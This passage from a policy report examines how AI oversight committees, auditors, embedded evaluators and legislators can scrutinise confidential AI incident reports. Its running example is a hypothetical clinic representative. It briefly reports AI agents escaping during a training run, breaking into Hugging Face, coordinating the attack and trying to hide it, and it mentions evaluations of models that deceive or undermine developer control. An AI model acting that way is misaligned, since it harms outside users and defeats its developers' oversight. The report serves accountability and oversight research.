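Based on these systems, Whitby could make several statements without revealing restricted facts. The committee's rules should authorise them before an incident, because it will be hard to agree on them after a disputed vote.

| Output | What Whitby might announce | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed gist | "The company says someone at the clinics changed the records. Our logs point to its agent." | The substance of the dispute, but not the proof |
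| Published dissent | "I voted against restarting because the company has not shown that its repair works." | The decision was not unanimous, and roughly why |
| Statement that access was refused | "I asked for four more pages about the clinics and did not get them." | How much she could check |
| Request for declassification | "I have asked for the release of the pages on harm to patients." | A reader of the file thinks that part of it is safe to publish |
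| Alert to a regulator or legislature | "I have referred a concern to the state attorney general." | A body with legal powers has received a warning |
| Resignation | "I have resigned because I could not represent the clinics under these rules." | Something went wrong, though usually not what |

The company could block a gist by arguing over its wording until after the vote. It could also propose one that is accurate but misleading, such as "Some records were affected," which might mean that the agent read them or that it altered them. Whitby might choose words that hint at a restricted fact. The committee's staff should therefore write the gist, with a deadline of perhaps two days, and the chair should decide any remaining dispute.

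A dissent can take much longer to appear. Travis LeBlanc, one of the members later dismissed from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, opposed its classified report on XKEYSCORE, a National Security Agency system for searching intercepted communications. The board finished the report in December 2020, but the public did not see his objections until June 2021, after officials declassified parts of them. Whitby should be able to publish her vote immediately and her reasons after a short review, in which officials could remove restricted facts but not criticism. The company also needs some protection, because it may be unable to answer an unfair dissent without revealing its own secrets. It could attach a reply of equal length.

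In 2018 the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee was investigating British involvement in the mistreatment of detainees, and the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from. The committee ended the inquiry early and said so when it published its findings, so readers knew the report was incomplete. Officials could prevent such a statement by making the refusal itself secret. The AI committee could avoid this by including a standard line in every decision on whether each member had read everything she asked for. A member could abuse this by asking for irrelevant pages just to complain about being refused, so the chair should be able to add a brief explanation.

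In the United States, anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document for release. Unlike most people, Whitby would know which document to request, though its title might also be secret. For a company's trade secrets, she would instead ask the committee to decide whether the reason for secrecy had expired. Officials can delay their answer for years. They can also release only the pages that support their decision, which may mislead people more than releasing nothing. Whitby should therefore be able to ask that the pages supporting the other side be released at the same time.

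An alert can reach someone with the power to act, but that person may have to keep the same secrets. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" by the government's secret interpretation of a surveillance law, but he could not reveal the details. The public learned from documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 that the government was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The European Scientific Panel's qualified alerts are more formal, but they need not become public either. A committee should let a member contact a named regulator without asking the chair first, because the chair may be part of the problem. A false alarm could harm the company, so the member should normally announce the referral only after the regulator has had time to assess it.

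Current AI law gives committee members little protection if they report a concern. California's law on the most capable models protects AI developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Neither Whitby nor the virologist works for the developer. The law also covers only reports of catastrophic danger or violations of its own rules, so it might not cover a dispute about three days of dialysis bookings.

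European law covers more people. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a violation through their work, including contractors, volunteers and non-executive members of a company's board. A member of a company's safety committee might therefore qualify, but it is less clear whether an unpaid member of a government committee would. The directive does not override national or European rules on classified information, and it generally does not protect people who go public unless official channels have failed or the danger is urgent.

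It is hard to stop a member from resigning, but a confidentiality agreement can stop her from explaining why. In 2004 Ian Macdonald, a leading British immigration lawyer, resigned as a special advocate in protest at the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial. He could give his reason publicly because it concerned the law, not the evidence he had read. In 2023 McCullough announced that he would take no new appointments as a special advocate, and blamed the government's failure to fix the system. Sandhurst, a Conservative peer, repeated the complaint while his party was in power, and ministers published their overdue response in May 2024.

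Resignation also harms the people the member represents. An excluded person may lose a lawyer who knows the secret evidence, and the clinics would lose their only reader of the company's report. The company might welcome Whitby's resignation, since one departure would hurt it less than the group resignation hurt Axon. Her agreement should let her give any reason for resigning that reveals no restricted fact, and the clinics should be able to send a successor who can read the same pages before the vote.

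## Outside scrutiny without a seat

A committee that refused Carol Whitby a seat could still have outsiders check the company's report on the clinics. It could use an auditor, researchers working inside the company, a group of legislators, or a public panel that reads only summaries. These outsiders differ in how much they see, how independent they are of the company, whether they represent the people harmed, and what they may publish.

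### Auditors and who pays them

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. An auditor at the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second level, she sees more non-public information and examines risks across the whole company. She could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues accept that nobody can yet conduct audits at the top two levels. An auditor at the lowest level might repeat the false claim on page 19 in good faith because she would be working from the company's own account.

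Under the proposal, directors, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full audit report, while everyone else, including the clinics, might get a summary or a redacted version. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, non-governmental groups that test AI models and would get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

An auditor who depends on a company for her next contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

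The best evidence on payment comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. They compared the usual system, in which each factory hired its own pollution auditor, with one that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that exceeded pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of payment. The results may also not fully apply to AI audits, because repeating a training run is harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions.

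The White House Accord has not separated AI companies from their auditors in this way. Its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but Anthropic and OpenAI have so far chosen their own. The board committees also promised in the Accord could choose them instead. Since 2002, American law has required listed companies to have a committee of independent directors choose their auditors, though the company still pays them.

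California's law on the most capable models also lets large developers decide whether to commission an outside audit. As enacted, it requires them to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A state could require an audit, but it would still have to decide who assigns the auditor and who pays her.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

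An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Sam Altman replied the same day that "employee-like access" was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same.

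Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to that promise. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the withheld text. These terms followed a dispute, with Reuters reporting days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published.

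Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells services built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, so it should explain how Accenture meets that standard.

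OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on November 16. OpenAI presented the work as part of its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

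Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. It describes a six-week study, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI supplies the computing power and equipment. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not like an employee's.

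Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would matter to Whitby, because the agent in her case escaped during a training run. An assessor could discover why it escaped but be unable to tell the clinics. The full findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so a representative of affected groups on that committee could read the unpublished results.

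Access to staff is also narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She noted that employees can point out what an investigator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

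Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Under one term he quotes, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This term protects OpenAI against rumours but could also suppress a true account. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, is closer to a contractor than a watchdog.

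METR has shown how to publish conclusions that rest partly on confidential information. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so readers can see where they have to trust METR.

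Outside evaluators also increase the number of people who see confidential information, and attackers may target them. METR disclosed that intruders stole one of its access keys for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it can afford better security than the kidney clinics can.

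### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the most thorough outside study of an AI incident so far. OpenAI let in two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another non-profit, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

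OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack, although its agents had been breaking into systems for two months, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. The three researchers had more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said this analysis, done with models similar to those under investigation, was often "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. With more time on site, the researchers might have checked more of the analysis themselves.

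Even so, they published 91 pages, including new details of how the agents coordinated the attack and tried to hide it. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months in 38 pages. Three outsiders without a seat or a vote therefore told the public more about that week than the company did, which a committee member bound by confidentiality could not have done.

But the time limit excluded important questions, such as why OpenAI's staff had missed warnings in the preceding weeks. In November California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. If the allegation is right, METR was allowed to study only a small part of the problem. METR also had to accept what OpenAI offered, whereas a state that sues can ask a court to order a company to produce documents.

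The July investigation is still a useful model for an AI committee because it combined access to internal evidence with a long public report. A committee could improve on it by setting the period and the number of days itself. In the July case, a committee could also have asked Hugging Face and its users, before the researchers arrived, what they wanted to know.

### Legislators with and without clearances

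Canada gives some legislators access to national secrets through its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, created in 2017. The committee has up to eleven members from both houses of Parliament. They need a top secret clearance and must keep what they learn secret for life. They review the work of government agencies, so an AI company's incident report would normally reach them only if an agency held it.

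Most members sit in the elected House of Commons and, unlike auditors, answer to voters, though up to three come from the appointed Senate. But the prime minister recommends all the members and chooses the chair. Ministers can withhold some information from the committee on national security grounds, and the prime minister can have secrets removed from its reports before Parliament receives them. By law, members who reveal secrets in Parliament also can't defend themselves by claiming parliamentary privilege, which protects what legislators say there. A judge struck down that rule in 2022, but an appeals court restored it in 2024.

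In June 2024 the committee reported that some members of Parliament had been "semi-witting or witting" participants in foreign interference. The public version named nobody. Two party leaders with clearances read the full report. Elizabeth May of the Greens was relieved, while Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats was more alarmed than before. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, declined a clearance because he thought it would limit what he could say. A public inquiry later found no evidence of members of Parliament conspiring with foreign states against Canada. Letting a trusted person read a secret file may therefore reassure nobody if the public summary is too vague and another reader disagrees.

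The British House of Commons has tried to examine AI companies without seeing their confidential files. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on October 13, 2026, at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why they had left over safety concerns. The committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the government's AI Security Institute. The public could watch and judge the answers, but the legislators could not check them against the companies' records.

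*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation to test models, so it has no guarantee of access before a release, or of any action when it disagrees with a company about a model's safety.

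The Commons committee wants a new AI law and a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent verification, pause risky training and block a release, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains. The committee can only recommend these powers, but if Parliament adopted them, a company could no longer decide on its own whether an outsider saw its model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also called for independent experts to assess how well companies manage risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

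### A public panel that works from gists

People harmed by an incident could also question the closed committee without reading its files. The committee could send a gist of the company's report to a panel of perhaps sixty people, including some from the clinics. The panel would discuss it in public and send back questions. The committee would publish an answer to each question or say what kind of reason prevented it from answering, such as an unfixed flaw or a trade secret.

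Suppose the gist says that the agent "opened some booking records". Whitby, who is on the panel, asks whether the company claims that the agent changed none of them. The committee confirms that it does, and she sends in her logs. The panel has then exposed the error on page 19, even though no member has read that page. The panel can also publish everything it knows, because it has received no restricted information.

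Answers can reveal secrets when people combine them. Each yes or no can halve the number of possibilities, so ten well-chosen questions can identify one software product among 1,024 (2^10). The committee would have to consider each answer together with its earlier ones. It should also refuse whole categories of question, because refusing only when the true answer was yes would reveal the answer.

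The panel depends on whoever writes the gist. If the gist left out the booking records, Whitby would have no reason to ask about them. An auditor who had read the whole report could check the gist before the panel received it and certify that it omitted no harm to outsiders. The committee might also ignore good questions, so its final decision should explain how it dealt with each question.

### Experts and the questions they answer

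The table compares the substitutes as they stand, or as a committee might set them up.

| Substitute | Depth of access | Independence | Speaks for affected groups? | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor whom the company hires | Depends on the level of assurance | Weaker if she needs the company's next contract | No | Usually a summary or redacted report |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk staff | Anthropic chose it but cannot veto its findings | No | Yes, with narrow redactions it can challenge |
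| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Takes no fee; OpenAI approves its staff | No | Released models only, and OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR's July investigation | One week of events, six days on site | OpenAI set the terms | No | Published a 91-page report |
| Canadian committee | Classified files, except what ministers withhold | Independent of companies, less so of the government | Voters in general, through its elected members | Reports, once the government has removed secrets |
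| Commons committee | Mostly what witnesses choose to tell it | Independent of companies | Voters in general | Nearly everything it hears |
| Public panel | Gists | High if the company has no part in choosing it | Yes, if it includes people who were harmed | Everything it receives |

A company might argue that good experts make Whitby's seat unnecessary. Experts will usually be better than she is at finding out what happened. Six METR employees can search the company's systems for months, while she would have an afternoon in a reading room with the company's forty-page report. They might find an event the report left out. They can also publish their reasoning, which her confidentiality agreement might forbid her from doing, and the company has already agreed to let them in.

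But experts answer questions someone else has chosen. OpenAI chose the week that METR could investigate in July. In its new assessment, METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run that it and OpenAI have agreed on. SecureBio is reviewing a single chapter. None of these assignments covers how an incident affected people outside the company, and an auditor could truthfully report that a repair works without learning that patients had missed dialysis.

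Letting auditors choose their own questions would solve only part of this problem, because their choices would reflect their expertise and their funders' interests. METR plans to use its new money to study what AI systems can do by themselves, how they might speed up their own development, and how well companies monitor them. Those subjects are important, but a kidney patient might want to ask about something else first.

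Experts also can't settle some questions. Suppose an auditor estimates that resuming the training run carries a 2 percent chance of another break-in. More access might improve the estimate, but it can't determine whether 2 percent is acceptable when the company benefits from a risk that other people bear. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that a government accountable to Parliament should make such decisions. That is a good argument against letting auditors, companies or one group of clinics decide. The clinics could still have a seat on a committee that advises the minister, because she needs to hear about the possible harms in order to weigh them.

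Whether an expert can replace Whitby therefore depends on the question. If the committee only needs to know whether the company has fixed a flaw, it can rely on the auditor, as Whitby would have to do anyway. If it must judge whether the harm was serious or the remaining risk is worth taking, it still needs Whitby, and she needs the auditor's findings to make that judgment. The committee could let each member add, for example, three questions to the auditor's assignment and not allow the company to remove them. Each member would then get the answers in as much detail as her access allowed.

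The clinics could submit questions in the same way without a seat. But they would have to write them before they knew what the company claimed, and they might not think to ask whether it denied changing their records. Whitby would find that denial on page 19 and could put her question to the auditor the same day.
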